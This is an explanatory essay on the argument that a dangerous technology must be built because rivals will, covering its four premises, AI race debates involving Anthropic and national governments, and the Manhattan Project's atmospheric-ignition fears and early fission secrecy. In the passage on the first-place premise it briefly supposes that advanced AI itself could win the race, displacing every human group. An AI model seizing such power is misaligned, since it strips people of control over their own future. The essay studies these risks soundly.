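# The argument that a dangerous technology must be built because rivals will build it, from the atomic bomb to AI

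## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to work?

People use the race-dynamics argument to justify building a technology they think could be catastrophic. They argue, roughly, that the technology is coming whatever they do, that whoever gets it first will have a great deal of power over everyone else, or at least over how things turn out, and that they would be more careful or more just with it than their rivals. They conclude that they should build it and try to get there first.

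During the Second World War, scientists worked on an atomic bomb for the United States and Britain because they feared Germany would build one first. The AI company Anthropic gives a similar reason for existing. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders.

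The argument takes its name from race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster and take fewer precautions because others may get there first. The pressure can be real even if the argument is a bad one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sketches how advocates of racing see the situation, then argues against them. Two rivals each choose to race or to hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Each side therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The 0 is the payoff for unilateral restraint, which means stopping or slowing without a promise that rivals will do the same.

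With AI, people usually see the prize as superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They place it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, which can then improve AI further. This process could improve chips and chip production as well as software, and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents have arguably started it already. The competitors are countries, chiefly the United States and China, and frontier AI companies, which build the most capable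 AI models of their time.

### The four premises

Stated quickly, the argument sounds like a single thought. It has at least four parts, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. The inevitability premise: someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. The first-place premise: it matters greatly who builds it first.
3. The better-hands premise: we would build or use it more safely or more justly than our rivals.
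4. The net-effect premise: our joining does more good by changing who leads than harm by speeding everyone up.

In a 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, came up with a scene that is useful for testing the argument's assumptions. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice and drown everybody, Bob might sprint anyway, and "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

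The argument works only if four things are true. First, the rival must be going to build the technology, because otherwise the builder creates the very danger it expected from the rival. Second, being first must matter. If whoever finishes second does just as well, there is no reason to race. Third, the builder must be more careful than the rival, or the public faces the same danger from a different source. Fourth, the builder's entry must not make a disaster more likely overall. If the rival keeps going, perhaps faster because it now has competition, the two projects together may cause a disaster that one alone would not have, even if the builder is more careful.

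The premises also come in degrees, which some invented numbers make clearer. Say that the chance of disaster is 20% if our rivals lead and 10% if we do. If we join, we have an even chance of leading, so the risk averages out at 15%. Add 3 points because one more competitor makes everybody hurry, and it comes to 18%. If we stay out and our rivals are certain to build the thing, the risk is 20%, so joining is slightly safer. Now suppose that without us they would have only an 80% chance of building it. Staying out then carries a risk of 16%, and joining is the worse choice. Or leave them certain to build it and let the cost of haste be 6 points instead of 3: joining now carries a risk of 21%. If we turn out to be no safer than they are, or if leading gives us no real influence over the outcome, it carries 23%. Nobody has to be wildly wrong about anything for the answer to flip. (These sums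 leave out the benefits of the technology, and also the harm a rival might do with a lead short of outright disaster, which for many advocates of racing is the main worry.)

People dispute all four premises in the case of AI. Whether the inevitability premise holds depends a lot on the time frame. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. That is a reason to think it will come someday, but a much weaker reason to think it will come in the next few years if the current leaders slow down. So someone can accept that superintelligence is inevitable in the long run and still favor pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed pacing in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*,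 where he argued that progress would "still seem fast" (Amodei 2026). Others reject the premise outright. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", arguing that technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is.

The first-place premise is strongest if the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* grants that AI might change everything, but questions whether it would still matter which of today's leaders won, since their present motives might not survive the change. The post argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power. Relying on such a change in motives would be risky. Grace worries instead that the winner may be the advanced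 AI itself, in which case no human group comes first.

The "better hands" premise combines two claims. The first is that care affects the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls people who talked about building AI as if it were a roll of the dice with some fixed chance of disaster. Amodei rejects this picture, arguing that the odds depend on what safeguards developers build, how carefully they train a model, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If the odds were fixed, it wouldn't matter who built AI, at least as far as accidents go. The second claim is that *we* are the careful ones, which could be false even if Amodei is right about the first. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry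 should be policing itself.

The remaining premise, the net-effect premise, is hard to check because it compares the actual world with one that nobody will ever see. In a post written at the think tank Convergence Analysis, Mateusz breaks the American case for racing into four theses of a slightly different kind: a superpower could in principle get a decisive strategic advantage from AI, it would be good if the United States had it, the United States can get it soon enough to make the pursuit worthwhile, and racing is still the best option after rivals react. The last is the closest to the net-effect premise. According to Mateusz, people usually debate that one and take the other three for granted. He also warns that a country can finish ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

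### Who is "we"?

Grace noticed that the "we" in "if we don't, someone worse will" sometimes means the West and sometimes one laboratory or company. The phrase covers three arguments that rest on different premises.

In the national version of the argument, our country must lead. When a reporter asked Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this version from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage; and some rival is racing or is likely to. This version relies mainly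 on the first-place premise, and its claim of inevitability is the belief that China will race anyway.

The national version also needs the better-hands premise if it makes a moral claim, that the world would be better off if this country won. The self-interested form doesn't need it, because a government that cares only about its own security can want to lead without thinking that its lead would be good for anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum target the self-interested form because it assumes less, though they think their objections work against both. Politicians tend to use the two interchangeably.

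They also conclude from it that the country should regulate lightly. Lawfare quotes a tech industry representative who called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules "important in the race against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this move the "Regulation Sacrifice". It requires the extra premise that rules would slow the country down enough for it to lose the lead. That premise could be false even if everything else in the national version were true.

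In the company version, the careful firm must be at the frontier. The rivals include other firms in the same country, and the prize needn't be world domination. A place among the leaders is enough to give the firm influence. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and have more effect on policy and industry norms. Amodei calls the aim a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. This version therefore needs only a weak first-place premise, but it depends heavily on the better-hands and net-effect premises, because a careful firm that gives its rivals a reason to hurry may do more harm than good. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

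A scientist or engineer deciding whether to take a job might use a personal version of the argument, that refusing would change nothing because someone else would take the job. This version rests almost entirely on the inevitability premise, applied to one person's job. But if refusing makes no difference, neither does joining, so the person can't also claim to be making the project safer. That claim needs the better-hands premise, that they would do the work better than whoever would replace them. Amodei remembers "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and part of his answer was that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, which amounts to claiming that he could make a difference.

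People can easily confuse the national version of the argument with the company version. In his September essay, Amodei explains the thinking behind Anthropic and writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He is using a national reason to justify a company's existence. But a country with several frontier AI companies might keep its lead if one of them quit, so the national version doesn't show that any particular firm has to exist. It also doesn't show which firm should be ahead. As Grace says, it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved.

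### Prediction and justification

The prediction that a technology cannot be stopped does not by itself justify building it, since the prediction fits other responses just as well, such as preparing defenses or trying to negotiate. The justification also needs the remaining premises, but people often skip them. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 forum post by someone who had just finished a course on AI safety, complains that certain circles treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom and discuss only when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether anyone can align it (get it to do what people intend).

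The people making this prediction can also affect whether it comes true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal on the experts who wanted to pause AI development: "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush. His forecast was reasonable, but if enough legislators make the same one, none of them will write a bill to pause development.

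Rivals can similarly end up racing because each expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower their initial payoffs for racing to account for its dangers and for doubts about whether the winner could dominate. If both sides hold back, each still gets 3. A country that races alone now also gets 3, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Racing then gains a country nothing against a rival who is holding back, but it is still the better reply to a rival who is racing, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A country that believes its rival is racing will race, the rival will see this and race too, and the first country's belief will seem to have been right all along. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what, because they don't think anyone is ever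 in that situation.

In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz warns that following this advice might set off the arms race that the commission thought it was responding to. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

People can race even when racing is not in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on World Spirit Sock Puppet, Grace compares this to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, though nobody is sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't prove that it is wise. But people who think it does will accept serious harm to others for the sake of speed, and will give up on persuading the other cities to stop because they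 assume that continuing is in those cities' interest.

If the belief that rivals will build a technology came true because people acted on it, it is still true. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other getting it first even more. If two governments really were in that position, a prediction that neither would stop alone would probably be right, however they had got there.

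## What did the bomb's makers fear about the atmosphere, and why did they go ahead?

The physicists who developed the first atomic bomb had to consider whether testing it might kill everyone on Earth. They feared that the heat of the explosion could start a runaway fusion of the nitrogen in the air, known as atmospheric ignition. If this could happen, it would not matter who got the bomb first, because an American explosion would be as deadly as a German one.

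In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, were working on the theory of the bomb in Berkeley. Hans Bethe, who was there and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the discussions in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. The group was already considering a bigger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would cause fusion in a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Edward Teller pointed out that the air is full of nitrogen, whose nuclei can also react with each other and release a lot of energy, and asked whether the bomb could set off the air too.

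Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and took a train east to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on vacation at a lake in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled in his memoir that the two men had decided they needed further experiments to be sure the air was safe.

Bethe, meanwhile, worked on the problem. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023). He found that Teller had made some unjustified assumptions, and that without them a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. By Bethe's account, this quickly convinced Teller, and it convinced Oppenheimer when he got back from Michigan.

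At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski calculate more carefully whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the two apparently wrote a report in 1943 that they never published. By the Trinity test in July 1945, the worry had faded, but Enrico Fermi still joked about it. The laboratory's historian Carr (2021) recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that hours before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether a successful explosion would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, was annoyed, but decided afterward that Fermi had calmed people down. Bethe said the atmosphere never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried about the initiator, a part he had helped design, and thought the bomb might fizzle.

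James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched from the base camp, was less sure. He had expected a quick flash, and when the light lasted several seconds, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire after all.

### The calculation

The fullest early account of the physics is LA-602, a report Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. People often mistakenly place it before the test; Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), for example, puts it about six months earlier. LA-602 can't have reassured anyone in July 1945, although it probably follows much the same reasoning as the wartime work. At that time, the physicists had Bethe's 1942 estimate and whatever Konopinski and Teller had since added to it.

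Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so two nitrogen nuclei in ordinary air never touch. If the air gets hot enough, they move fast enough to overcome the repulsion, or to have a fair chance of quantum tunneling through it. They can then react to form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). That is about two million times the energy from burning one molecule of methane.

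The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. To calculate how much energy the air would produce, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, which nobody had measured. They decided to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react and release the full 17.7 MeV. They also considered nitrogen reacting with hydrogen, in case an explosion raised clouds of steam over the ocean, and found that this wouldn't add much.

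The hot region loses energy mostly through its electrons. The fragments from each reaction share their energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with the much lighter electrons. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays. The air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region and cool it.

LA-602 compares the two rates using a "safety factor", the energy lost divided by the energy produced. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor depends on temperature, because in hotter air more nuclei overcome their repulsion and the gains start to catch up with the losses. Physicists often give such temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV is about 12 billion degrees. At 3 MeV the losses were 60 times the gains, according to David Hawkins's official technical history of the laboratory, written in 1947. (He may have taken the number from LA-602 rather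 than from wartime work.) At a little over 10 MeV the factor fell to about 1.6. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced by Horgan (2023) in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, notes that the three men found this uncomfortably low, given how much they didn't know.

But no bomb could have made the air that hot. Wiescher and Langanke put the air around a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler than the temperature at which the safety margin was smallest. The heated region would also have had to be large. LA-602 gives the smallest region that could sustain the reaction as a ball of air 57 meters in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, while the Trinity device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The thousand-ton figure assumes that all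 the energy would go into the air, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of it would.

They were also confident because, even if a bomb somehow heated a much larger region, the escaping light would keep hitting hot electrons and carry off even more of their energy. This is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton whom Oppenheimer had gone to see in Michigan.

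LA-602 ends less firmly than it begins. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they left open a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive fallout. They wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it. They were thinking about future hydrogen bombs as well as the bombs of 1945, which may explain some of their caution.

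### Compton's "three in a million"

The number people usually cite comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would not proceed if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million. Calculation then "proved the figures slightly less", and the project continued.

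In Buck's version, three in a million is the limit Compton set, and the estimate is an unstated number just below it. Later writers have blurred this. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited three in a million as if it were the calculated risk. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

No one is likely to have calculated such a probability, and LA-602 doesn't contain one. A safety factor of 60 is a ratio of energies. To turn it into a chance of disaster, somebody would have had to estimate how likely the inputs were to be wrong by a factor of 60, and there is no sign of such an estimate in LA-602 or in Hawkins's history. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton, who supposedly set the threshold, never saw the calculations that were supposed to meet it, neither Bethe's own nor Konopinski's better ones. Bethe said this was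 why the idea went on haunting Compton.

Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of the interview really took place, since many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The match does suggest that many of the quotations are at least Compton's own words. The number has less support, because Buck gave it in her own prose.

Dudley's "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a scenario in which one explosion would ignite all the nitrogen in the air and all the hydrogen in the oceans. In a reply, Bethe denied that there had ever been a three-in-a-million chance of ignition, or any chance at all: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He agreed with Dudley that there must never be a nuclear war, but saw no need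 to add a false reason to the many good ones.

Government officials asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory about Dudley's claims, and its director, Roger Batzel, replied that no nuclear weapon could start such a reaction, even one with an unrealistically high yield. Dudley conceded some points and then raised new possibilities, including a reaction between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in seawater. The *Bulletin*'s editor answered this himself, explaining that the reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. He ended the exchange there because, he said, he feared that another reply from Bethe would prolong it.

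Bethe was right about the physics. At Teller's request, a group under Gregory Breit redid the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and came to essentially the same conclusion. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge used an accelerator built for the purpose to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they do so less often than LA-602 had assumed. One of the physicists, Alexander Zucker, said that nobody had told him directly why the government wanted to know. After Dudley's article, scientists at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain, and even then a bomb at least several hundred thousand times more powerful than any ever tested.

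### How much could they trust it?

All of that came after Trinity, and the decision should be judged by how sure anyone was entitled to be in July 1945. Bethe said that he was completely certain, though Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe had grown sick of the subject and played down how much concern there had been. Three months after the test, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risk had been greater at Trinity because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so it suited him to make the earlier test sound riskier, but he had also raised the problem and worked on it the longest.

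The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues have worked out a general reason for caution about calculations like this. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, the number holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

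Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure of one in a billion, which now adds very little to the total risk. Ord and colleagues don't think one in a thousand is a pessimistic guess at the error rate. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and retraction catches only some errors.

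The same reasoning applies when somebody calculates that something is impossible. The risk is then zero if the calculation is right, but the risk from the calculation being wrong is unchanged. If somebody is 99.9% confident that a disaster is "simply impossible", the risk could still be well above three in a million.

Ord and colleagues separate errors in a theory, errors in the model that applies it to a particular case, and arithmetic mistakes. For the atmosphere, the theory was strong. Hawkins wrote that the forces between nuclei were among the best understood phenomena in physics. The model was weaker, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted when they mentioned more complicated ways of burning.

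Physicists from the same laboratory later made a serious mistake about a fusion explosion. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the predicted yield at 5 megatons, and Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* puts it at about 6. The actual yield was about three times Ord's figure. The explosion spread radioactivity over a much larger area than planned and caused an international incident. The designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel would do nothing, but it contributed more energy than the lithium-6. They had spent longer on this calculation than their predecessors had spent on the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion. Ord thinks we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error when the whole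 world is at stake. Given Castle Bravo, he isn't confident that the wartime work met that standard.

This is a good argument for humility, but it proves less about Trinity than it seems to. To predict Castle Bravo's yield, its designers had to get every important reaction right. Bethe and Konopinski only had to show that the energy produced by the air would stay below a certain level, and they could do that by exaggerating everything that might raise it. LA-602 already assumes that nitrogen reacts about as readily as it possibly could, so its calculation can't leave out that reaction as the Bravo designers left out lithium-7's. A threefold error in the wrong direction would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6 but only cut a factor of 60 to 20, and even that factor applied to air far hotter than a bomb could make it.

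Bethe also had a practical argument. Deuterium is far easier to fuse than nitrogen, and in 1942 the Berkeley group had thought that an atomic bomb might ignite it easily. Igniting deuterium turned out to be very hard even on purpose, so anyone who had struggled with that problem had reason to doubt that a bomb would ignite the air by accident.

The disagreement is about the last part of the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If we take Compton's limit at face value and assume a 1% chance of a serious error, the test would have stayed within the limit as long as the chance of ignition, given such an error, was below 3 in 10,000. Bethe would have put that chance much lower, because most conceivable mistakes in the calculation would still have left the air far too cold to burn. That seems right, but it was the judgment of the people who had done the calculation, and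 the best way to check such a judgment is to give the problem to somebody else. Ord and colleagues make the general point that no argument can rule out its own errors, but a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are wrong. Breit's group supplied something like that for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, whereas nobody from outside the project had checked the work before the Trinity test.

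### What the race did to the decision

In his most famous remark on the subject, Compton recalled thinking that ignition would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. Because the rival was Hitler, he had about as strong a case for needing to build the bomb first as anyone in a race has ever had, but he still thought some risks were too great to take for the sake of winning.

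The remark assumes that giving up the bomb would have kept the world safe from ignition. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German program could have set off the same disaster. If Compton had believed that the Germans were sure to build a bomb and hadn't noticed the danger, he would have expected stopping the American project to bring a Nazi victory and, quite possibly, the end of the world. The obvious remedy, warning the German physicists, would have meant telling a wartime enemy what the Americans were working on and how far they had got.

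Compton and Oppenheimer never had to face that choice. According to Ball, they felt that the threat of a German bomb left them no option but to press on, and they decided to have the risk calculated as they went. This was less reckless than it sounds, because only exploding a bomb carried the risk, and in 1942 the first explosion was three years away. They could do the research and check its safety at the same time, provided that they were willing to stop if the result was bad. Nobody can know whether they would have stopped, because the result was reassuring.

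By the time of the test, the situation Compton described no longer existed, because Germany had surrendered in May. The deadline for Trinity came from the Potsdam conference, where President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin and needed to know whether he had a working bomb. Carr writes that Groves ordered the test for July 16 and that nobody was going to postpone it. They did wait an hour and a half for a storm to pass, partly because rain would have brought concentrated fallout down on people living nearby. The deadline probably had no effect on the question of the atmosphere, which most of the physicists had considered closed for years, but it would have made the question harder to reopen.

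The race had its clearest effect on who reviewed the calculations. Because of wartime secrecy, no outside scientist did, and Ord remarks that an ordinary academic paper gets more external scrutiny than these calculations received. The reviewers also wanted the bomb to work and believed that their country needed it, which is a reason to worry about wishful thinking even among very good physicists. Ord suggests that, without giving up secrecy, they could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and had a separate group analyze the problem from scratch. Either would have cost little compared with the rest of the project.

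Ord also questions whether one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everybody else that the checking was good enough. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar objection in 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode a bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that to an outsider, any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bridgman was afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had risked the world on flimsy evidence, though he didn't expect the ocean to explode. In the same month as Bridgman's letter, Bethe published an article in the *Bulletin* on whether air or water could explode, so at least part of the argument was public by then.

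In Germany, a related worry reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep nuclear fission under control with absolute certainty, or whether the chain reaction might continue. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Hitler, Speer wrote, was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star, though he sometimes joked that scientists would set the globe on fire one day. The fear was that fission would never stop, rather than that nitrogen in the air would fuse, and the story rests on Speer's memory of conversations from decades before. Ball's explanation is that Hitler was put off because German scientists doubted they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, rather than because of this danger.

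## Was there a race with Germany, and what happened when it ended?

The fear of a German atomic bomb began with a discovery in Berlin. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected barium, whose atoms are only a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with Hahn before she fled Germany earlier that year, puzzled over the result with her nephew Otto Frisch. They realized that the uranium nucleus had split, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*. If each split also released neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy for a bomb.

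### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, tried to stop the race before it started. Early in 1939, he proposed that physicists in America, Britain and France should not publish anything about chain reactions that could help Germany. Enrico Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* that he went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

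By mid-March, Szilard's and Fermi's experiments at Columbia University had shown that fission does release neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. The main holdout was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had already published the news that fission releases neutrons and was now measuring how many.

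Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team could lose the credit and the money for its research, and copies of secret papers would probably reach Germany anyway. In effect, he thought his team should publish because the results would come out regardless.

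He was wrong about the competition. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working hard on the question, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. A mistaken news release also led the French to think that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their main result. Columbia's decision to publish rested partly on another mistake. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

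In April 1939, French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. Both countries started official research. Keeping the estimate secret could hardly have stopped the Germans from making the measurement themselves, since they had discovered fission, but it might have delayed them.

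A second attempt to withhold uranium research worked better. In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them. Fermi had already agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use graphite. Weart thinks withholding it may have changed the course of the war, because German scientists decided against graphite, which he attributes to a measurement error, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that the German measurement was correct for the less pure graphite available in Germany. Even so, German scientists would have learned from Fermi's measurement that purer graphite was worth making.

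The silence was meant to keep information from Germany, but it also helped alert the Soviet Union. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had published a paper on uranium in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, which JF Ptak Science Books describes as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942, Flerov looked through foreign journals for reactions to it. He found none, and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. This was not Stalin's only warning, since Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the work there.

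### The case for building a bomb

In July 1939, after his first attempt at secrecy had failed, Szilard calculated that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction. He began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to warn Belgium. The plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. It asked the government to secure uranium and keep in touch with the physicists. The letter reached Roosevelt only in October, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

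In his letter, Einstein (1939) described a bomb that might destroy a whole port, though he called this far from certain. The evidence about Germany was thin. He wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium.

The American government was in no hurry. At a meeting that October, an army officer told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner answered that in that case perhaps someone should cut the army's budget, and the officer promised them $2,000 for graphite. The committee later promised $6,000, but the money didn't come until the following spring. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring.

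Otto Frisch had meanwhile moved to Britain, where he worked with Rudolf Peierls, another refugee. In March 1940, they calculated in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, would be enough for a bomb. The true amount was about 30 times larger, so the bomb looked much easier to build than it was. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the same idea, and thought it quite possible that nobody had, but the physics they relied on was public. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, and that the best reply would be to threaten to use another. Because separating the uranium would take months, they thought it would be too late to start once Germany had a bomb.

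Frisch and Peierls needed only a weak inevitability premise, that Germany might build a bomb, because the harm would be so great if it did. Their first-place premise could also be weak, since a deterrent works even if the other side gets its bomb slightly earlier. They wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, and warned that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not be able to use it.

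The British committee that studied the idea, code-named MAUD, concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable and that the material for it could be ready by the end of 1943. According to the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), the committee thought the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. This reason did not depend on Germany or any other particular enemy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the committee's work with helping the American effort make better progress.

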